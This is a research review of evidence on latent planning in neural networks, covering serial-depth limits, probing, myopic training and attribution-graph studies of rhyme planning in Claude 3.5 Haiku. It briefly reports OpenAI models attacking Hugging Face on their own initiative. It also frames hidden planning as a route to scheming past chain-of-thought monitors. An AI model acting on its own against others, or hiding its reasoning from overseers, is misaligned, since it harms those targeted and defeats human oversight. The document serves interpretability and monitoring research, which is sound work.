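# How much planning neural networks do within a single forward pass: the evidence

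## What a forward pass is and what would count as planning in one

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. One run through the whole stack is a forward pass. A chess network needs only one pass to turn a board position into a move. A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, uses each pass to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. It then adds that token to the text and runs again. Researchers have only recently found ways to test whether networks plan within a pass, before producing any output.

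In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered whether training might produce a network that searches through possible plans, scores them against an objective represented inside it, and picks the ones that score well. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer. On their account, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so good results alone do not prove that it is one. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably without doing any search, because its designer and not the cap did the searching. They worried that a network's internal objective might differ from the one its developers trained it on, and that the difference might stay hidden until the network met conditions unlike its training.

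Today's reasoning models do much of their deliberating in a chain of thought, the intermediate steps they write out before answering. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, credits this technique with most of the advances in reasoning of the past two years. People can also read the steps. After several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative in July 2026, a policy researcher told Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …*, that reading the models' written reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened. Investigators would have much less evidence if a model's planning never reached the text. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call planning that a model does without putting it into words latent planning, and say one reason to study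 it is that it could let a model scheme without alerting its monitors.

### One prompt followed through the network

"Someone who handles financial records is" is one of Hanna and Ameisen's test cases, an unfinished sentence for a model to continue. The model first splits the text into tokens, which we will assume are the six words. It then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. The first layer replaces each of the six vectors with an updated vector of the same length, and each later layer does the same to the vectors from the layer before it. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. A model with 40 layers produces 240 hidden states for these six tokens, each typically thousands of numbers long.

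Each layer has two steps. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. At the position of "is", the layer assigns a weight to every position up to and including that one, and mixes in information from their hidden states in proportion to the weights. Attention can't use later positions, so the state at "financial" can reflect "handles" but not "records". The state at "is" can draw on the whole sentence. The second step is a feed-forward step that transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the state at "is" into a score for every token in its vocabulary and picks a token with a high score, ideally "an".

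It is slightly strange that a word-by-word process gets this right. None of the six words requires "an" rather than "a", and the right article depends on a noun the model has not yet produced.

The second pass runs with "an" at the end of the text. The model has already calculated keys and values, the vectors that attention needs, from the hidden states at earlier positions. It keeps them in the KV cache, and the new position reads from this cache at every layer. So if the first pass formed some representation of "accountant" at the position of "is", the second pass and all later ones can use it. A position whose hidden state holds a plan that can guide many later tokens in this way is called a planning site.

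*State over Tokens* (2025) points out that the cache holds only states that the model could recompute from the tokens, and would recompute at every step if it had no cache. A plan stored there is therefore fully determined by the text so far, although someone who reads only the text may not know that the plan exists.

### How many steps fit into a pass

Each layer needs the output of the one below, so the layers run in order. A layer can process all positions in parallel, which allows an enormous amount of arithmetic in one pass, but the number of layers limits how long a calculation can be when each step needs the previous result. Stored states do not remove this limit. Layer 21 at a later position can use what layer 20 produced at an earlier one, but the output of layer 40 cannot go back to layer 1. In an ordinary transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, only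 a written token can carry information from a late layer back to the first, as Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah explain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026).

The number of layers limits how far a model can develop a plan without writing anything, even if the plan lasts over many tokens. If a plan forms at layer 20 of 40, every later pass can use it, but each further step of hidden work on it takes at least one layer, so at most 20 steps remain. To go further, the model has to write something and start again from the text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) therefore assigns a whole run of written reasoning, however long, the same depth of unwritten computation as one forward pass at the maximum text length.

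Layers are a rough unit, because architectures differ in how much computation each layer does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead measure circuit depth. They treat the network as a circuit of elementary operations, each on one or two numbers, and count the longest chain of operations from input to output. The network's depth is the length of that chain in the circuit of reasonable size that makes it shortest. Adding up n numbers, for instance, takes about log₂ n steps, since a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, until one number remains. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so the published figures are upper bounds. They range from 4,490 steps for the smallest of Google's open Gemma 3 models in the analysis to 11,662 for the largest. The bounds grow slowly with text length. For the largest model, the bound is 11,322 plus 20 for every doubling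 of the text.

With a slightly different set of elementary operations, Sheffield and colleagues arrive at a rule of thumb for standard transformers:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of a hidden state, S is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets round up. For a model with 40 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a text of 32,768 tokens, the formula gives 40 × (48 + 15 + 17) = 3,200. Doubling the number of layers would double this total, while doubling the length of the text would add only 40. No open model that writes out its reasoning exceeds 17,000 by the paper's count. These are steps of arithmetic, and even a modest inference, such as the one from financial records to accountants, presumably takes a great many of them. The figures therefore limit how much serial work a forward pass can do, but they don't show how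 many steps of planning that allows.

Some newer designs allow more sequential computation in a single pass. A looped transformer sends its hidden states through the same layers more than once before it produces a token. Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice and so has an effective depth of 44. In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is also looped. Raschka thinks this is highly likely but notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim takes this as a sign that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. A more radical design would feed a hidden state back into the first layer in place of a token. Depth would then grow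 with every such step, so the limit on a single pass would no longer be a good guide to how long a model can reason without producing visible text.

### The constant-time objection

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that a process with so few serial steps cannot plan. They wrote that a system that takes constant time over each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Their example is asking a language model whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic, yes or no. This problem is semi-decidable, which means that a procedure can eventually confirm every theorem that follows, but no such procedure always halts on those that do not. No fixed amount of time is enough for every case, yet a model that has to answer with its next token spends no longer on a hard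 case than on an easy one of the same length.

Complexity theory supports a more careful version of the same idea. Markov decision processes are the standard mathematical model of choosing actions step by step under uncertainty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result that, if some widely believed conjectures hold, low-depth circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning in these processes. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass.

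Both arguments are sound, but they concern methods that must work for every instance, however large. They don't establish the problem size at which a particular 40-layer network fails, or rule out a network that prepares a few words or moves ahead in situations much like those it trained on. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) argues similarly that people are poor planners in general but still plan ahead when they speak, and that shaping a line of verse to end in a rhyme does not take much planning capacity. How much planning fits into a pass therefore has to be measured.

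Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated the objection that a model can take more time by writing out its steps. They argue that this changes the task the model was set. That point can be granted here, because the dispute about planning inside a pass concerns what happens before any step appears. Writing out steps does lift the constant-time limit for the run as a whole, but a model doesn't necessarily do more computation on harder problems. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) studied small transformers trained on the recorded steps of A\*, a classic path-finding algorithm, and reports only a loose correlation between the length of the steps they wrote and the difficulty of the problem.

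### Forward and backward planning

Before anyone can measure latent planning, they need a definition that a network could fail to meet. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions. Given an input of n tokens, the model must hold an internal representation of some later token or concept t, and this representation must do two things:

1. It causes the model to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1. This is forward planning.
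2. It causes the model to output a context that suits t. This is backward planning.

In the accountant example, t is "accountant" and k is 2. A representation of "accountant" at the word "is" has to cause the model to produce "accountant" two tokens later and make it more likely to choose "an" just before that. Hanna and Ameisen report that it does both in the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, an open model family.

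The causal requirement matters because a future word can be predictable from a model's hidden states without the model having planned it. Earlier studies often took such predictability as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Anyone with access to its hidden states could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no planning, because each number follows from the one before.

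Forward planning alone is not enough either. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent "Austin" as early as the word "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from saying "Austin" later. But the model would have produced the word in between, "is", whichever city it had represented.

Maar and colleagues use nearly the same two conditions. In their version, the representation can encode a property of the coming word, such as an ending in "-ight", so a model can count as planning a rhyme before it has selected a specific word.

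This is a weak requirement by the standards of automated planning, the field Kambhampati and colleagues come from. For them, planning means assembling actions into a sequence that will work when carried out, which requires dealing with the ways one subgoal can interfere with another. Choosing "an" in anticipation of "accountant" involves none of this. Much of the disagreement over whether language models plan is about which standard to use, and one can consistently hold that models plan in Hanna and Ameisen's sense but not in Kambhampati's.

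### Look-ahead, search and pattern recognition

Chess illustrates what lies between those two standards. Suppose a network sacrifices its rook in a position where the sacrifice wins by force three moves later.

A chess network that chooses a sacrifice in a single forward pass may have done so by learned pattern recognition. The sacrifice tended to be right in the many training positions with the same arrangement of king and rook, so the network outputs it without representing anything that comes after. It may instead have used look-ahead, meaning that somewhere in the pass it represents the opponent's reply and its own next move, and those representations help cause it to choose the sacrifice. Look-ahead requires only one line of play. To search, the network would have to generate several lines, evaluate where each leads, and choose among them.

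The move on the board is the same in all three cases, as in the bottle-cap problem. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the internals of a strong chess network to distinguish look-ahead from simple heuristics, and found look-ahead in some positions. That finding alone does not establish search. How far ahead a network represents the future does not determine how many alternatives it considers, and *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) treats these as separate questions for language models.

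Hubinger and colleagues' mesa-optimizer is among the more demanding standards for planning, since it requires search and an internally represented objective to guide that search. Latent planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense requires neither. A model might represent the word "accountant" simply because it is associated with financial records, without considering any other noun, and that representation could still cause the model to choose "an" as the article. Pattern recognition would then have supplied the plan, and look-ahead would have used it. Real networks may well combine the two in this way, so a demonstration of one is weak evidence against the other.

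### Four methods for looking inside

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's hidden states, such as the word that will come two tokens later. If the probe succeeds on new text, the hidden states contain that information in a form it can extract. But probes are known to pick up information that the network ignores. A probe can also succeed without any planning by the network, because of what *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) calls breadcrumbs, which is information that the model computes for the present token and that happens to be relevant to later ones. The input itself may also contain what the probe needs. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained probes at every loop of a tiny looped transformer and they all scored perfectly, but so did control probes given only the unprocessed input.

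Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects a network's output. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy a hidden state from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. For example, they could run the model on "Someone who teaches children is", take the hidden state at "is" from a middle layer, and put it in the same place in the run on the accountant sentence. If the model then outputs "a" instead of "an", that state carried something that decides the article. Patching alone cannot identify what it was, because a whole hidden state holds many things at once. It could be a representation of "teacher" or merely a tendency to say "a". A patch that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

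In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to a hidden state. Maar and colleagues average the hidden states at the question mark over a set of questions whose answer is "eye" and subtract the average over questions whose answer is "heart". They multiply the difference by 1.5 and add it to the hidden state of a new question, only at the question mark. If the model then answers "eye", something at the question mark can control a word several tokens later. If the model also changes the preceding "a" to "an", the intervention has produced backward planning too. Steering is weaker evidence that the model plans on its own, because the experimenter inserted the plan. A network might follow an inserted plan more readily than it forms one itself, particularly when the added direction is stronger than anything that occurs naturally. Taking the direction from the model's ordinary activity, as Maar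 and colleagues do, reduces this concern but does not eliminate it.

An attribution graph is the most detailed of these tools. To build one, researchers first train a substitute for the network's feed-forward steps that represents their work as features, which are directions of activity that ideally each stand for one recognizable concept. They then trace which features raised or lowered which others, all the way to the output. A graph for the accountant sentence can show a route from "financial" and "records" through an "accountant" feature to one that promotes "an", an intermediate step that patching leaves unclear. A graph is only as good as the substitute, and people have to label the features by looking at what activates them. Hanna and Ameisen's version also holds the attention weights fixed, so it can trace what information moved between positions but cannot explain why the network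 attended to those positions. Each graph also covers only one prompt. Because of these limits, researchers tend to treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by switching off the features it identifies to see whether the output changes as predicted.

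## Probing studies: future words that can be read from hidden states

In *Future Lens*, an early probing study, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked how much a single hidden state reveals about the tokens after the next one. They studied GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". Finding "New" in the hidden state at "in" is expected, because that pass has to produce "New". They wanted to know whether the same state also contains "York".

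Their simplest probes were linear: they multiply the hidden state by a matrix to get a score for every token. At layer 14, these probes predicted the right token about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it. A more elaborate method was right just over 48% of the time. It copies the hidden state into GPT-J while the model is processing an unrelated prompt optimized for this purpose, and the remaining layers then process it. Some of this gain may come from an easier test, because the method also feeds "New" back in before predicting what follows. The researchers also tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which presumably favors predictable text.

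The same method was right 95% of the time when GPT-J was at least 90% confident of its next token, and 26% of the time when its confidence was below 30%. Stock phrases fit this pattern: for the prompt "Marty McFly from", the state at layer 25 already yields "Back to the Future". But future tokens were no easier to recover inside multi-token names than elsewhere. Future tokens were easiest to read in the middle layers, whereas the next token was easiest to read at the last layer.

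Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, moved from single words to properties of a whole response. They took hidden states from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at the end of the prompt, before any output, and trained small neural networks to predict six things:

- how long the response would be
- how many steps a mathematical solution would take
- which of four animals the model would put into a story
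- which of five options it would choose after a short explanation
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether it would judge a factual statement correctly

The probes beat chance on all six, including when the researchers trained them on one dataset and tested them on another. Within a model family, the probes did better on larger models.

Several of these properties depend heavily on the prompt. A harder medical question makes a wrong answer more likely, and some requests call for long responses whoever answers them. A probe could therefore do well by detecting the difficulty or type of request, even if the model had no plan. Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own responses. These estimates were far worse than the probes' predictions, and the researchers conclude that the models hold planning information they cannot report. The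 gap may only mean that a probe trained on many examples can easily predict length from a request. The choice of animal in a story is a better test, because the opening sentence usually doesn't determine it.

### The next paragraph

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover an entire paragraph from the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, at the paragraph break before it. They used two decoders. The first is a linear map from the hidden states to a numerical summary of the coming paragraph, which a separate model turns back into text. The second copies the hidden states into an otherwise blank prompt and has Llama continue from there. They compared each recovered paragraph with the one Llama had written, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1 and another model's judgment of whether the subjects were at least related.

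| Source of the paragraph | Similarity to the original | Related subject or closer |
|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 | 4% |
| Hidden states copied into a blank prompt | 0.43 | 43% |
| Hidden states through the linear map | 0.55 | 76% |
| Llama continuing from the full text | 0.82 | 99% |

For comparison, showing the model the first five tokens of the real paragraph gave a similarity of 0.50.

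The blank prompt is a weak baseline, because consecutive paragraphs of an article usually share a subject, and a hidden state that recorded only that subject would easily beat it. A further test with Gemma-2-9B is more informative because the second paragraph changes the subject, for instance from blockchain to Mayan architecture. Over 20 such pairs, similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 when Pochinkov and colleagues decoded from tokens before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The model seems to represent the next topic only when it is about to write about it. When the researchers tried to recover an outline of a whole response from the hidden states at its start, they got the general subject in about half the cases and very little detail.

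*Future Lens* tested distances of up to four tokens. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested longer distances on ordinary text, as a control for experiments on rhyme. They had three models continue passages from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and trained linear probes to predict the token a given number of places ahead. A probe succeeded if the right token was among its top five guesses. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens no probe, at any layer of any model, did better than guessing from word frequency.

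This result is a useful corrective, but it concerns exact words. A hidden state can indicate a paragraph's subject without indicating its eighth word, so the result is compatible with *ParaScopes*. The probes also learned from only 1,000 passages, which is few for predicting rare words, so they could have missed a faint signal. Similar probes did much better on couplets, where a rhyme constrains a word about eight tokens away, so distance is not the only limit.

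### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Training scores each pass only on the next token, so it is not obvious why a hidden state would contain information about later ones. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* compares two explanations. In the first, called breadcrumbs, what the model computes for the present token also happens to be useful for later ones. In the second, called pre-caching, the model computes something only because it will help later, even if it is useless for the present token.

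Ordinary training can produce either. The model predicts every token in a passage, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the total error. Because position 10 can read the hidden states at position 4, an error at position 10 also changes how the model computes things at position 4. Write ℓⱼ for the error at position j, and θᵢ for the weights as used at position i. The algorithm then follows the sum

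Σ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ over all pairs with i ≤ j

The terms with i < j reward work done early for the sake of later tokens. The researchers removed them and kept only those with i = j, which they call myopic training. Later positions can still read earlier hidden states, but training no longer adjusts those states to reduce errors at later positions. A myopic model can therefore use breadcrumbs, but its training does not reward pre-caching. The myopia gap is the difference between its error and the lower error of an ordinarily trained model, and it measures how much pre-caching helps.

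They first checked the method on an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. The network receives a random number xₙ at each position, along with a flag that is on with probability p. If the flag is off, it must output xₙ. If the flag is on, it must output

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

A two-layer network cannot easily compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position, before it is needed, and add up the stored values when a flag appears. A network trained in the ordinary way learned to do this. When the chance of a flag at each position, p, was 0.3, its error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic network and 1.26 for one that always outputs zero. Ordinary training still led to pre-caching when p was 0.01, even though each stored sine then had about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of never being needed.

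The results for language were different. The researchers trained several versions of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, from scratch. The version that could not read earlier positions had an error of 5.33, compared with 3.40 for the myopic version and 3.28 for the ordinary one. Reading earlier positions therefore reduced the error by 2.05, and 1.93 of that reduction (94%) did not require pre-caching.

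The gap grew with size in Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and was no longer negligible in the largest. These models started from weights produced by ordinary training, so the comparison shows how well a model performs once training stops rewarding preparation. A model trained without that reward from the beginning may perform differently. The trend suggests that today's much larger models pre-cache more, but it is weak evidence for how much more.

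*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), a follow-up on Gemma 2, examined which features help a linear map predict tokens up to five places ahead. Pre-cached features contributed less than features the model had learned for predicting the next token. The paper calls this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and concludes that such look-ahead does not come from implicit planning.

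That conclusion depends on what counts as planning. In the sentence about financial records, the representation of "accountant" is a breadcrumb because it immediately helps the model choose "an", so myopic training would not discourage it. Yet it meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for latent planning. Backward planning even requires a plan to be useful before the planned word arrives. A small myopia gap is good evidence that a model seldom does work purely for later use, but not evidence against planning of this kind.

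### How far ahead, and how many continuations

*Internal Planning in Language Models* takes a different approach, partly because a trained probe may contribute abilities of its own. The researchers compress groups of hidden states into a small set of codes, then count how often particular codes occur together. From these counts they calculate mutual information:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

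The sum runs over all pairs of codes a and b. The result is zero if knowing one code doesn't help predict the other, and rises as they become more closely related. A summarizes the model's hidden states over the whole prompt, and B summarizes the last-layer state from which the model produces some later token. The researchers stress that mutual information is not a direct measure of planning and that only comparisons within one experiment are meaningful.

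The researchers trained models the size of the smallest GPT-3 on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model continued sentences from an invented grammar, and the information in its hidden states about later tokens fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens. In the second, the model received a list of connections between numbered nodes and had to write out a path from a start node to a goal. The information did not fade in the same way here, and on short paths the hidden states over the prompt carried more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. This would fit a model that works backwards from the goal, but the researchers also suggest that the node next to the goal may just be less uncertain. In these tasks, the distance ahead at which hidden states carried information depended on what the task required.

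The path task was also used to test whether a model's hidden states hold information about several possible continuations at once. Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy, with no nodes in common. When the model wrote one correct path, the researchers compared how much information its earlier hidden states held about the other correct path and about the decoy. On short paths, the hidden states held 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy. On long paths, where the model solved only 60% of the problems, the ratio dropped to 1.45. Training another model to predict several tokens at once raised the ratio on long paths to 1.82 and accuracy to 85%, but on short paths the ratio and accuracy were slightly lower than with ordinary training.

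So the models distinguished a correct path they never wrote from a wrong one. Making that distinction is part of search, but the ratio does not show whether the models evaluated the two paths or chose between them. A model could get a ratio above 1 just by marking every node that lies on some route to the goal.

### Why a readable word may go unused

A model that always picks its highest-scoring token produces only one response to each prompt. A probe powerful enough to contain a copy of the model could therefore recover the whole response from the prompt alone, even if the model had planned none of it. This is one reason to keep probes small. Dong and colleagues found that enlarging their probes stopped helping well before 128 hidden units, so the information was fairly easy to extract. But a model may not use information that is easy to extract, and they leave testing for causal influence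 to future work.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this on the animal stories. They gave models the first sentence of a story, asked for a second sentence introducing an animal, and trained a probe to predict the animal from the hidden states at the prompt's last token. On Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues had also tested, the probe's F1 score was 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first, similar to the earlier results. (F1 combines precision and recall, and guessing among four equally common animals would give about 0.25.) Hanna and Ameisen then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and replaced the hidden states at the last token, in every layer, with those from the other prompt. If the model had used those states to determine the animal, this swap should have made it write the other one. That happened in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal did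 not change.

This is strong evidence that the states the probe read did not, on their own, decide the animal. The model could still have used a plan stored at several earlier tokens, which the patch did not change. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge this, and note that the patch worked better on Llama-3-8B than on the Qwen models. They still doubt that planning took place, because the words before the animal rarely depend on which animal it is. For example, one story continued with "a small, curious fox", and those adjectives would suit many animals. Ma and Rui similarly found that, for rhymes, only one of their models relied on information that probes could read at the line break.

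Some features that represent a future token also affect the tokens before it. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for features that point to a later token, then suppressed them early. They counted a feature as planning only if suppressing it changed the next token and at least one token in between, and also removed the later token from the output. They counted it as improvisation if it mattered only just before its token appeared. Gemma-2-2B both planned and improvised when writing short programs. In one task, it had to sort a list by the second element of each entry, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was already active when the model was about to write a comma, eight tokens before the "1". When that feature was suppressed, Gemma wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma and never produced the "1", and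 the program failed its test.

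## Attribution graphs: rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The last word of a rhyming couplet has to rhyme with the end of the line above and also make sense in its own line. A model could write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only when it gets to the end, or it could pick a rhyme before starting the line and write toward it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated which of these Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Anthropic released this small commercial model in October 2024. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead.

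The paper uses attribution graphs to study the couplet and other cases, including a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, two-digit addition, and written reasoning that did not match the model's computation.

### From network to graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build such a graph. Their substitute for the network's feed-forward steps is a cross-layer transcoder, a large collection of features. Each feature reads the hidden state x at one layer and computes its activity as

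a = JumpReLU(w · x)

Here w is a list of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets the result to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. An active feature contributes to the feed-forward output of its own layer and every later layer. Training pushes the transcoder to reproduce the outputs of the real feed-forward steps with as few active features as possible. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token. Its outputs differ from the real ones by a normalized error of 21.7%.

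The network with its feed-forward steps swapped out in this way is called the replacement model, and it only roughly approximates the original. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts, which excluded tokens that the original could predict very easily. So when Ameisen and colleagues study a particular prompt, they add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the real output at every layer and position. They also freeze the attention weights, and the scaling factors used to normalize the hidden states, at their values from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, although it may compute that output differently.

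With these parts frozen, the input to each feature is a simple sum. If a feature s has activity a(s), and w(s→t) is the total weight of the direct connections from s to a later feature t, then the edge between them in the graph has the value

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The input to t, before the threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges. As an invented example, suppose a feature for words rhyming with "it" has activity 4 and connects to a "rabbit" feature with weight 0.5, so it contributes 2. If everything else contributes 1, the total input to "rabbit" is 3, and two-thirds of it comes from the rhyme feature.

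Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers need a way to find the important ones. They take the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and rescale so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If M is the matrix of these rescaled edges, the total influence of every node on every other is

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. M covers direct connections, M² covers paths of two steps, and so on. Dropping the nodes with little influence on the output usually makes the graph about ten times smaller, while it explains only 20% less of the model's behavior. The researchers then group the remaining features by hand and give the groups labels such as "rabbit".

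### What a graph leaves out

Because attribution graphs are computed with the attention weights frozen, they don't show why the model attends to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Haiku correctly continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". That is true but uninformative, because it leaves out how the model found the earlier word. This happens in the attention weights, presumably by looking for whatever had followed "Aunt" before. In the rhyme experiment, the graph likewise doesn't show why the model attended to the line break when it did, so it may miss part of what stops the model from writing "rabbit" as soon as the line begins.

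The differences that the researchers add back appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect other nodes but are themselves unexplained. For one request with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why Haiku had refused it. Graphs also omit inactive features by default, so an option that the model considers and then suppresses will usually not appear.

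The frozen model might also respond to a change differently from the real one. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence that graphs assign to one feature over another with the actual effect of switching the first one off, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good a few layers later but much worse after many layers. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

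### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The prompt consists of a request for a rhyming couplet and the couplet's first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". When Haiku picks the most likely token at every step, it continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from "rabbit" and found that an important part of the path ran through the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. If Haiku were improvising, features for the rhyme and features for the meaning should have come together at the end of the second line to favor the word. In the graph, features at the word "it" activate features for the rhyme, which activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break. Six words later, at "starving", the "rabbit" features activate others that promote "rabbit" as the next word. The full graph also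 contains features for parts of the sound, such as the "ab" that both candidates share with "grab".

The rhyme features are probably less precise than their labels suggest. In a later review by researchers from five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that, to find a rhyme for "bent", models seem to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es", along with some for "-ent" itself. The researchers don't know whether the models really combine several rough representations or the transcoder splits one clean representation into pieces.

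A second graph, traced back from the word "like", provides evidence on whether the plan affects the words before the rhyme. The same "rabbit" features appear in it and promote features for comparisons, which are normally active before phrases such as "like a". A comparison is a sensible way to end a line about somebody's hunger with "rabbit".

Hanna and Ameisen based their two conditions for latent planning on this experiment. If each word is one token and the line break is at position n, a representation of "rabbit" at n causes the model to output "rabbit" at n + 7, which is forward planning. It also makes "like" more probable at n + 4, which is backward planning. The planned-word features don't seem specialized for planning. Hanna and Ameisen note that in Haiku, as in their own models, these features appear simply to represent the word.

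### Changing the plan

Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on Haiku. They had settled the feature labels and groupings before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

The researchers first suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break. Haiku then wrote a different line, ending in "habit". The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, with a transition that suits "habit" replacing "like". The researchers sampled 500 continuations for each intervention and found that changing the planned word altered the structure of the whole line.

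This is the best evidence that Haiku had a plan of its own, because the intervention removes something the model had formed and inserts nothing in its place. Suppression alone doesn't rule out the possibility that Haiku became less likely to write "like a", started a different sentence, and only found "habit" at the end. The graph is evidence against this, since "habit" was already active at the line break.

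Inserting a new plan tests more directly whether the model writes toward whatever is at the line break. The researchers took a "green" feature from another poem and activated it there, and Haiku wrote a sensible line ending in "green". Since "green" does not rhyme with "grab it", the inserted feature must have caused that choice.

The researchers also tried the intervention at one token after another, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features, adding the "green" feature, and measuring the probability of a different final word. The intervention had an effect only at the line break. A feature that merely pushed the model to say "green" next should work best immediately before the final word, but intervening there had no effect.

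Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, argues that an intervention that has an effect at only one position does not by itself show planning. If that position were right before the rhyme, the model could still be improvising, and the intervention would just be biasing its next word. The Haiku result is evidence of planning because the intervention works at a position before the line begins, and because features for the candidate words are active there even without intervention.

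Part of the contrast between positions may arise because Ameisen and colleagues keep attention weights fixed at their values from the undisturbed run in their perturbation experiments. If the position test did the same, information would still have flowed to later words from the usual positions, and a plan inserted elsewhere might never have reached them. The test would then confirm where Haiku normally stores the rhyme, but it wouldn't show that Haiku couldn't use one stored elsewhere.

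For a broader test, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light" and originally continued "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, the second line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

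The wording of these lines leads up to their last word, so the injection changed more than the last word itself. Others are more strained. In a poem about a chatbot named Claude, the injection produced the line "who tried to be helpful and green", which is grammatical but hard to make sense of. Three of the four published "rabbit" lines introduce the animal with "like a", just as the original couplet does. The model may therefore be relying on a simple association between comparisons and animals that have little to do with the subject, which would still be backward planning, but of a rather easy kind.

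One of the lines listed as a success ends in "hare". The researchers may have counted close synonyms, or the example may be a mistake. Either way, the line suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word, which fits Hanna and Ameisen's view that planning features are ordinary features used for a particular purpose.

### How strong the evidence is

The experiment shows that Haiku can plan a rhyme before writing the line, but it provides much less evidence about how often the model does so. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the word, or Haiku may have improvised. They couldn't determine which. They present their case studies as existence proofs, chosen partly because the method worked on them.

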